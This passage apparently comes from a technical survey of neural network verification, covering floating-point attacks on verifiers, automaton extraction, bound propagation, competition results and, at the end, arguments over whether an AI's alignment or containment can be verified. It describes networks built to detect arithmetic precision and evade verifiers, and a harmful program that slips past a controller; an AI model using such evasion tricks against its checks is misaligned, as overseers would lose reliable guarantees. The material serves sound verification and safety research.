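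Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with actual verifiers by developing an efficient way to find inputs that violate properties two verifiers had certified. Henzinger and colleagues also describe earlier work on a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the precision used to run it.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a verifier that correctly bounds a network's exact output from one that correctly bounds the deployed program's output. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These were deliberate attacks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary trained networks have the same problem.

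Verifying the rounded arithmetic directly avoids this mismatch. For linear specifications, verification is still NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic, but this result assumes that the verifier knows exactly how the hardware calculates. Szász and colleagues argue that verification is much harder in deployments where the calculation can vary. Even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, depending on which are added first, and each way may round differently.

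A proof about real numbers still applies to the program if it leaves enough room for rounding error. For example, if rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, proving that the exact output is always at least 0.51 guarantees that the computed output is always at least 0.5. The limit on the rounding error must hold for every order of operations that the hardware might use.

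## Extracting automata and grammars from trained networks

A recurrent network on a real chip may have more hidden states than any computer could list and still behave very simply. For example, if a network has learned the log rule perfectly, it accepts exactly the logs with no deletion d before the first confirmation c, and a three-state automaton accepts the same logs. We could therefore learn a small automaton from the network's behaviour and verify it instead, which graph search can do quickly. The main difficulty is showing that the automaton and the network agree.

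### Angluin's L* algorithm

Most of this work builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a finite automaton for an unknown regular language through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that language. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

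Suppose the unknown language is the set of logs that follow the log rule. L* fills in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

1. L* starts with the empty string ε as its only prefix and only suffix, and tries adding each token. The strings ε, c and o belong to the language but d does not, so d needs its own state.
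2. The strings dc, dd and do are all outside the language, like d, so no further state is needed yet. L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the logs with no d.
3. The equivalence query returns a counterexample such as "cd", which follows the rule although the automaton rejects it. L* adds d as a second suffix.
4. The rows for ε and c now differ, because "d" breaks the rule and "cd" does not. L* gives c its own state.

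| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by d |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Accept | Reject |
| c | Accept | Accept |
| d | Reject | Reject |

Adding another token to any of these prefixes produces no new row, so L* builds an automaton with three states, which are the waiting, permitted and violated states of the log rule. The next equivalence query confirms that it is correct. The whole process takes two equivalence queries, plus membership queries on 17 different strings.

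L* separates two states only when some string is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so its automaton never has more states than the smallest correct one. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* must finish if the language is regular.

### Why equivalence queries are the weak point

Running a network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are much harder. If the proposed automaton accepts nothing, answering the query means deciding whether the network also accepts nothing, which is undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic. Such a network may also recognise a language that isn't regular, and then L* would never finish even if every query were answered correctly. Fixed precision removes both problems in principle, but the network's state graph is usually far too large to search.

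Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replace the exact equivalence query with a comparison between L*'s automaton and a second, rough model of the network. They build this model by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. The first hidden vector to reach a region determines whether the whole region accepts and where each token leads from it.

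A program explores the two models in parallel. Any string it finds that the network and L*'s automaton classify differently is a counterexample. The models also conflict when two strings *u* and *v* reach the same region but different states of L*'s automaton. That automaton has no redundant states, so some suffix *s* is accepted from one of the two states and rejected from the other. The program runs the network on *us* and *vs*. If the automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network also accepts one and rejects the other, so the program splits the region to separate *u* and *v*.

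Every counterexample found this way is real. But the search stops when the two models agree with each other, and Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee they agree with the network. A region can contain vectors that behave quite differently from the one the program examined.

### Experiments with abstraction refinement

The method works well when a network has learned a simple language. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on seven standard test languages, none of which needs more than five states. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages and recovered exactly the intended language in 36 cases. In one of the others, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network badly. An older method, which cuts the range of every hidden value in half, didn't finish within 1,000 seconds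 on their networks, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

Their results on networks that had not learned the intended language are more interesting for verification. They trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it was 100 per cent accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than one supplied at the start.

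The email network also shows where extraction fails. After 178 seconds, L* had built an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and it made no further progress before the time limit. Nobody could have used that automaton to verify the network, although the misclassified addresses were still real errors.

Balanced brackets cause a different difficulty, because no finite automaton can recognise them at every depth. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample led to one that handled one more level. L* reached depth 8 within 400 seconds, compared with 2 or 3 when random sampling supplied the counterexamples. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, despite its perfect score on more than 44,000 training strings.

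### Sampling with a guarantee

Random sampling finds fewer counterexamples, but it does come with a theorem. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that learns a probably approximately correct automaton. The user chooses an error *e* and a failure probability δ. For the *i*-th equivalence query, the algorithm draws

$$m_i = \frac{1}{e}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

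random strings, rounded up, and compares the automaton with the network on each. If they agree on all of them, the algorithm stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, it doesn't stop at an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction *e* of strings, weighted by how likely the sampler is to draw them.

Suppose the automaton is wrong on a random sample with probability greater than *e*. The chance that $m_i$ independent samples all miss the errors is then below $(1-e)^{m_i}$, which the formula keeps to at most $\delta/2^i$. Over all queries, the chance of wrongly accepting an automaton this inaccurate is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ.

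With *e* = δ = 0.01, the first query needs 530 strings and the third needs 669. Raising the confidence by reducing δ to 0.0001 adds only 461 strings to the first sample, whereas reducing the error *e* to 0.0001, with δ still at 0.01, raises that sample to 52,984. An error of one in a billion would take more than five billion strings.

A guarantee with *e* = 0.01 still allows 10,000 mistakes in every million strings from the same distribution, and it doesn't cover strings from any other distribution. Suppose a network breaks the log rule on one log of 20 tokens, and the sampler draws logs of that length uniformly. There are about 3.5 billion such logs, so a sample of 530 has about one chance in 6.6 million of containing the bad one, but someone who knows which log it is can send it every time.

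L* might also never finish, so Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, cap the number of states. If the automaton still disagrees with the network when the cap is reached, they calculate a weaker error bound. On a network that models a cruise controller, they asked for an error of 1 per cent and got an average bound of about 7 per cent. When they asked for 0.1 per cent, the average bound was about 23 per cent.

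### Checking a rule through the automaton

Suppose the automata method proves that an extracted automaton obeys some rule. The network can then break the rule only on strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, so the proof covers the network only where the two agree. With the sampling guarantee, the probability of drawing a string on which the network breaks the rule is at most *e*, with confidence 1 − δ.

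If the automaton breaks the rule, running the offending string on the network shows whether the violation is genuine or a false alarm.

False alarms can be common. The rule for the cruise-control network required the driver to accelerate before braking and again before each later braking. With *e* = δ = 0.01, four of five attempts to extract an automaton finished in time, and three of the four automata accepted strings that broke the rule. The network rejected all the counterexamples that the checker produced. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million more strings for each faulty automaton and found none that broke the rule and that the network accepted.

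Property-directed verification checks the rule during learning and uses false alarms to correct the automaton. Each time L* proposes an automaton, the verifier first tests it against the rule. If it finds a string that violates the rule, it runs that string on the network. If the network also accepts the string, the verifier reports a bug. Otherwise, it gives the string to L* as a counterexample. It needs a sampled equivalence query only when the proposed automaton obeys the rule. This method tends to find short violations quickly, and the automaton can be used to find more. For example, if the network accepts the forbidden log "od" and the automaton has a loop on o at the start, the verifier can also try "ood", "oood" and so on to find out whether the error is systematic.

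### Learning only the violations

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid false alarms by applying L* to the set of violations instead of the network's whole language. A string belongs to this set if the network accepts it and the rule forbids it, so a membership query needs one run of the network and one check of the rule. Until one of these queries finds a real violation, any automaton L* proposes accepts no strings.

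The method only checks the rule on single strings, so the rule can be another network or any context-free grammar, which the automata method can't handle as a specification.

On the cruise-control network, every run ended with an empty automaton, after an average of 4 milliseconds when *e* = δ = 0.01. An empty automaton gives no stronger guarantee than random testing, because about 460 random strings without a violation also show, with 99 per cent confidence, that violations make up at most 1 per cent of the distribution. L* is more useful when violations exist, because the resulting automaton describes them.

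Mayr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network trained to model an online shop, after planting faulty sequences in its training data. Using the method, they found that the network broke both rules they tested. One rule forbade buying from an empty cart, and the automaton showed that the network allowed this whenever a user had opened a session and listed the products.

Another of their experiments shows how much an empty result can depend on chance. They trained a network to 99.646 per cent accuracy on strings with two kinds of bracket, and used the grammar for those strings as the rule. With *e* = δ = 0.005, one of five runs found a real violation. Judging by the reported running times, the other four stopped almost immediately with an empty result. These results are consistent because violations can exist and still make up less than 0.5 per cent of the distribution.

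### From automata to grammars

The sequence of automata that L* proposes for balanced brackets has an obvious pattern, with each automaton handling one more level than the last. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use such patterns to guess a context-free grammar. If successive automata accept ab, then ab and aabb, then ab, aabb and aaabbb, each step has inserted another "ab" in the middle. Repeating that step forever gives the grammar

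$$S \to ab \qquad S \to aSb.$$

Real sequences contain errors, so their algorithm ignores any pattern that appears only once. They tested it on networks trained on 15 context-free languages and judged the grammar correct for ten, partly correct for one and incorrect for four. Three of the failures involved languages that allow alternatives in the same place, such as "ab" or "cd". L* had added the alternatives at different steps, and the algorithm couldn't combine them into one rule. The fourth failed because the extracted automata were too noisy.

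A grammar is "correct" here if it matches the one that generated the training data, even if it doesn't match the network. Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to generalise beyond what the network has learned, and they note that a fixed-precision network can handle brackets only up to a limited depth. Such a grammar is useful for understanding what a network has approximately learned, or for correcting its mistakes. For verification, the mismatch is a serious drawback, because the grammar leaves out the network's errors and so may obey a rule that the network breaks.

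### Extraction from transformers

Weiss and colleagues' method divides a network's hidden state into regions, but a transformer has no running state of that kind. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends their approach to transformers. According to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), it does this by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracting an automaton from the recurrent network. A proof about the automaton therefore carries over to the transformer only if the automaton matches the recurrent network and the recurrent network matches the transformer. The Moore machines paper argues that the intermediate network is unnecessary and extracts Moore machines, which are finite automata with an output attached to each state, directly from the transformer.

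The sampling methods only need to run a system on chosen strings, so in principle they work for any transformer that accepts or rejects text. A language model produces probabilities instead, so for recurrent language models Yellin and Weiss choose a threshold and accept a string if the model gives every token at least that probability and then gives the end-of-sequence symbol more than that probability.

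Vocabulary size is a greater obstacle. L* has to try every token from every state, and these experiments used alphabets of a few dozen symbols at most. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, learning an automaton with 100 states using a table with 20 suffixes would take about 100 million membership queries.

### What a complete proof would need

As with the simplified models of C programs, the automaton need not match the network exactly, as long as it obeys the rule and accepts everything the network accepts. But checking the second condition means showing that the network accepts no string that the automaton rejects. This is the same type of problem as checking the original rule, so using a learned automaton doesn't remove the difficulty.

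The automaton can still help if someone finds a region of hidden vectors for each of its states and proves three things:

- The network's starting vector lies in the region for the automaton's starting state.
- From every vector in a region, each token leads to the region for the automaton's next state.
- The network accepts at every vector in the regions for accepting states and rejects at every vector in the others.

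The network and the automaton then agree on strings of every length. As with the safe regions for control loops, an algorithm can check these conditions if the network uses ReLU units and the regions have linear boundaries. Weiss and colleagues check only sampled vectors in their regions and leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work. Suitable regions with linear boundaries may not exist, even for a network whose language is regular.

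Other researchers analyse the recurrent network directly. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, calculate bounds on the hidden values at each step to prove local robustness. The bounds are approximate, and their errors can build up as the sequence gets longer. Lin and Hong reduce these errors by splitting the ranges of hidden values at the steps that matter most, so that each ReLU unit is exactly linear on each part. Their proofs need no surrogate automaton, but each covers only inputs close to a given sequence.

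## Practical verifiers and what they prove

Most practical verifiers calculate bounds on the values inside a network, as Lin and Hong's method does for recurrent networks. This is much faster than checking every combination of active ReLU units, but the bounds may be too loose to prove the property being checked. Bollig's exact maximum network is small enough to demonstrate this looseness by hand.

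### Interval bounds

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The network computes

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the second unit has the same output range. The third unit receives a number between −1 and 0, so it always outputs 0. Adding these ranges puts the network's output between 0 and 2.

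The true range is 0 to 1, so the calculation is sound. But it can't prove that the output is at most 1, because it treats the first two units as if they could both output 1 on the same input. This is impossible, since the first outputs 1 only when $x_2 = 0$, and then the second outputs 0.

Cutting the input region into smaller squares of side *h* lowers the bound to 1 + *h*. With ten thousand squares of side 0.01, the verifier can prove that the output is at most 1.01, but it cannot prove that the output is at most 1 with any finite number of squares.

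### Symbolic bounds and a split

A verifier can keep formulas instead of ranges. Since $x_2$ is never negative here, the second unit outputs exactly $x_2$ and the third outputs 0, leaving

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2.$$

Only the first unit can be either active or inactive. The output is $x_1$ when it is active and $x_2$ when it is inactive. Neither exceeds 1, so the proof needs only two cases instead of the eight that three units could require.

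### Linear bounds

To avoid splitting every undecided unit, linear bound propagation encloses each of them between two straight lines. If a unit's input *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then for any α from 0 to 1

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

For the first unit, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. The output is then at most $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$, which is never more than 1.5. This bound removes half of the interval method's error without any splitting.

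The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose we want to show that the output is at least $x_1$. The lower line gives

$$N(x_1, x_2) - x_1 \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha)(x_2 - x_1).$$

The right side is 0 when α = 1, which proves the property, but it can be as low as −1 when α = 0, which proves nothing. Verifiers therefore adjust the α of every undecided unit by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of α gives a sound bound, so stopping early leaves the bound less precise but still sound.

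### Abstract interpretation

Intervals and linear bounds are examples of abstract interpretation, a general method from program analysis. The method passes a simple shape through the network layer by layer, ensuring at each step that the shape contains every value the network could produce.

A zonotope is a shape that remembers how values depend on each other. It writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The inputs become $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$, and the output of the maximum network becomes

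$$0.75 + 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3,$$

where $e_3$ covers the error from approximating the first unit. The range is again 0 to 1.5.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that such methods work well in practice, although they can make "stupid mistakes" when the shapes grow too large. It also discusses theorems that extend the universal approximation property of neural networks to interval verification. These theorems show that a similar network exists that interval bounds can handle, but the construction probably produces an exponentially large network.

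### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, creates one subproblem where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. It discards every subproblem where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. For a ReLU network this process always finishes, but in the worst case it has to check all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ undecided units.

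The verifier also has to use what each split reveals. Consider again the property that the output is at least $x_1$, in the case where the first unit is inactive. The output is then $x_2$, and over the whole square $x_2 - x_1$ can be −1. But the unit is inactive only when $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$. For any β ≥ 0, adding $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ can therefore only lower the value, so

$$x_2 - x_1 \;\ge\; (1 - \beta)(x_2 - x_1),$$

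and β = 1 completes the proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN takes its name from these two kinds of adjustable number. It calculates bounds for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, and for smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming.

### Solver-based tools

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, first uses linear programming to look for a point that satisfies all the linear conditions, ignoring the ReLU units. It then tries to repair any unit whose output doesn't match its input, and splits a unit into two cases only if repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas, which is to record conflicts so that it doesn't explore them again. For example, if it finds that unit 3 can't be active while unit 7 is inactive, it skips that combination for the rest of the search.

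The table assumes exact arithmetic and correct code.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Yes | No | About two runs of the network |
| Linear bounds, zonotopes | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Branch and bound on ReLU units | Yes | Yes, if it solves the final linear cases exactly | Exponential in the worst case |
| Solver-based search on ReLU networks | Yes | Yes | Exponential in the worst case |
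| Randomised smoothing | Up to a chosen probability of error | No | A fixed number of runs of the network |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks that are too large for the other methods, because it only needs to run them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a classifier that adds random noise to an image many times, runs an existing classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

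Moving an image a short distance can change the probability of each label only by a limited amount, because the two clouds of noisy copies overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability at least *p* > 1/2, then no change of length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here length means ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

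Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives *R* = 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ at the same confidence would require about 24 million copies, even if they all got the same label.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 pixel values, a change of length 0.5 would alter each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

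The certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier. Altering a single pixel may still change the original network's output. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which is slower and noisier.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition gives the best evidence of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. For the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

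α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, solved 2,679. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, managed 544 proofs.

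These benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time per instance | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 |
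| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 |

When the ACAS Xu benchmark first appeared, some instances took days to solve and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the time limit.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change, but failed on 77 instances for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The transformer benchmark had already excluded instances that simple linear bounds could prove.

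One benchmark encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, using the idea behind the NP-hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to add undecided units without changing the function it computes. PyRAT solved 78 per cent of this benchmark, and the top two tools solved all of it. How easily a tool can verify a network therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

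The 94 per cent figure depends on which instances are counted. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the total, and without them the figure falls to 91 per cent. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks.

Many of the image classifiers were also easier to verify because their developers had trained them for verification, but such training reduces accuracy. Ordinary training exceeds 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. In one benchmark, a classifier trained for verification labels 83.5 per cent of these images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0 per cent both correct and robust when each pixel value may change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5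 per cent. Even for networks trained this way, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds.

### Wrong answers

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

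They can also miss false proofs, which cost points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have a much better method, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark excludes nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so it may not expose unsound tools. ACT's results on a benchmark of distorted digit images are a reason for caution, since other tools found eight violations there, while ACT found one and gave seven incorrect answers.

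SoundnessBench addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. A more thorough remedy would be to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

### Verifying transformers

Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If *q* and *k* each lie between 0 and 1, then *qk* ≤ *q* and *qk* ≤ *k*. The smaller of *q* and *k* is a tighter bound, but it isn't linear, and tracking both options through many layers takes exponential time.

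Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, turn this into a problem that verifiers already handle well. The smaller of the two values is

$$\min(q, k) = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k),$$

so the lower line for a ReLU unit gives the linear bound (1 − α)*q* + α*k*. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues amounts to always choosing α = 0. Liu and colleagues offer a fast version that picks 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule, and a slower one that optimises every α.

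They tested both on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were encoders with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers and about 14.5 million parameters. For each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed. With six layers, the optimised version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method. But it took 974 seconds per task on one dataset, compared with 11 for the earlier method and 13 for the fast version.

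These proofs allow a change to only one word. They cover a region around the vector that represents the word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this region may contain few vectors of real words. A proof may therefore cover hardly any actual sentences, and a counterexample may not correspond to any text.

The competition's sentence classifiers have a similar gap. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, which a network with one hidden layer then classifies. In one dataset, this network recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks a box around the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contain a violation, but the violating vector need not come from any sentence. The proofs for the other 418 cover only the small classifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt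 and colleagues, 2025) calls this distance between a verified network and the problem it is meant to solve the embedding gap.

### Proofs based on a network's internal workings

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of why a network works to shorten the proof, whereas the methods above need no such explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

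"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size.

A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism. Attention goes mostly to the largest number, and the network copies that number to the output. The proof only has to bound how much attention the other numbers can attract and how much they can disturb the output, so one calculation can cover many inputs. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, usually below the true accuracy.

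Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of how the network works and to give weaker bounds, but the bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to the network.

The main obstacle to short proofs was "structureless error", which comes from the small irregular numbers that remain after an explanation accounts for most of a weight matrix. A short proof can't include a separate check of each number, so it has to use a worst-case bound. If 64 of these numbers can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 6.4, although random signs would typically produce a shift of about 0.8. In a deeper network, these worst cases compound from layer to layer.

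Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

An accuracy guarantee, like the sampling guarantee for extracted automata, allows some errors. A network for the four-number task could be 99 per cent accurate and still fail on more than 167,000 inputs.

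### Which properties and how large a network

Cordeiro and colleagues divide verified properties into three kinds: those that hold near given data points, those that hold for all inputs, and those that come from the application. Examples from the work above fit these groups, plus a fourth, average accuracy.

| Kind of property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Near given inputs | An image keeps its label when pixels change slightly or the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre; a review keeps its label when one word's vector moves; an object detector still finds an object |
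| Across a whole input range | Two networks agree; a larger input never gives a smaller output |
| Rules for one application | A collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching; a drone controller is stable; predicted power flows stay within limits |
| Average performance | A small transformer finds the largest of four numbers with at least a stated accuracy |

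Most of the competition's image benchmarks belong in the first row. A proof of this kind covers only a small region around one test image, so it gives no guarantee for a photograph of a new object.

The application rules are more useful to an engineer, but they involve few inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five, and the drone benchmark has six. Engineers could write these rules as inequalities because each input is a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed.

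The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Kimi K2, released with public weights in 2025, has about a trillion. TinyBERT is roughly 70,000 times smaller than Kimi K2, and the proofs about it cover one classification of one review with one altered word.

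## Arguments that AI alignment cannot be verified

Verifiers can already handle some networks with over a hundred million parameters, and they keep improving. Some researchers argue that no amount of progress will let them verify alignment, which means roughly that an AI system does what people intend and avoids harming them. The argument comes from computability theory:

1. The AI belongs to a Turing-complete class of systems.
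2. Being aligned, or harmless, is a non-trivial behavioural property of systems in that class.
3. Verifying alignment means having one procedure that answers correctly for every member of the class.
4. By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists.
5. Alignment therefore cannot be verified.

The conclusion follows if the first three premises are true, but all three are open to challenge.

### Containing a superintelligence

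The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which returns true if program *R* will harm humans when it runs on input *D*, a description of the state of the world. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise.

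The proof that no algorithm can compute Harm reduces the halting problem to it, much as Franco and Gershenson do with their agent. The program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine *T* on an input *I* in isolation and then, if *T* halts, carries out an operation that harms humans. The proof extends to a superintelligence, assuming that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation.

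The proof is correct, but it only rules out predicting harm before the program runs. Suppose a guard lets HaltHarm run and intercepts the harmful operation. If *T* halts, the guard stops the program just before that operation. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it. The guard prevents all the harm without interfering with any harmless run or solving the halting problem. This works because the harmful operation is explicit. It would be much harder if the harm came from a long series of ordinary actions.

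In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, co-author Iyad Rahwan concludes, "In effect, this makes the containment algorithm unusable". The theorem doesn't support this, because a controller could use a sound but incomplete verifier and block every program that the verifier can't certify within a fixed time. It would block some harmless programs, which Alfonseca and colleagues count as a failure of containment. They infer that the error rate will stay above zero even in the best case. That is true if blocking a harmless program counts as an error, but the controller can still block every harmful program.

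The proof keeps the program fixed and varies only its input, so even for this one program, no algorithm can determine for every input whether it is harmful. But a developer can easily show that HaltHarm is not safe on every input, since any machine that halts immediately is a counterexample.

### Does the AI belong to a Turing-complete class?

In the March 2026 preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) claimed that Rice's theorem covers modern transformer-based systems, citing proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. Those proofs need unlimited generated text and either growing precision or a growing context window. In the current version, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment* (May 2026), Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem does not cover deployed language models with a fixed context and finite precision.

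The premise is more plausible for an agent that can use external memory and run programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that verification methods for restricted classes of programs can't help with a superintelligence, because it will be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. The choice of language doesn't establish this, since almost all software is written in Turing-complete languages, including programs that are easy to verify.

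*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. This is a reasonable answer for some systems, but it is less convincing for agents that write and run code, which are useful largely because they can run whatever program a task requires.

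### Is alignment a behavioural property?

Any sensible definition of harmlessness is non-trivial, because a program that does nothing is harmless and some other programs are not. It is less clear that harmlessness is behavioural, meaning that it depends only on the function a program computes. An automatic brake that gives the right command a minute late is unsafe, even though it computes the same function as a safe brake that responds immediately.

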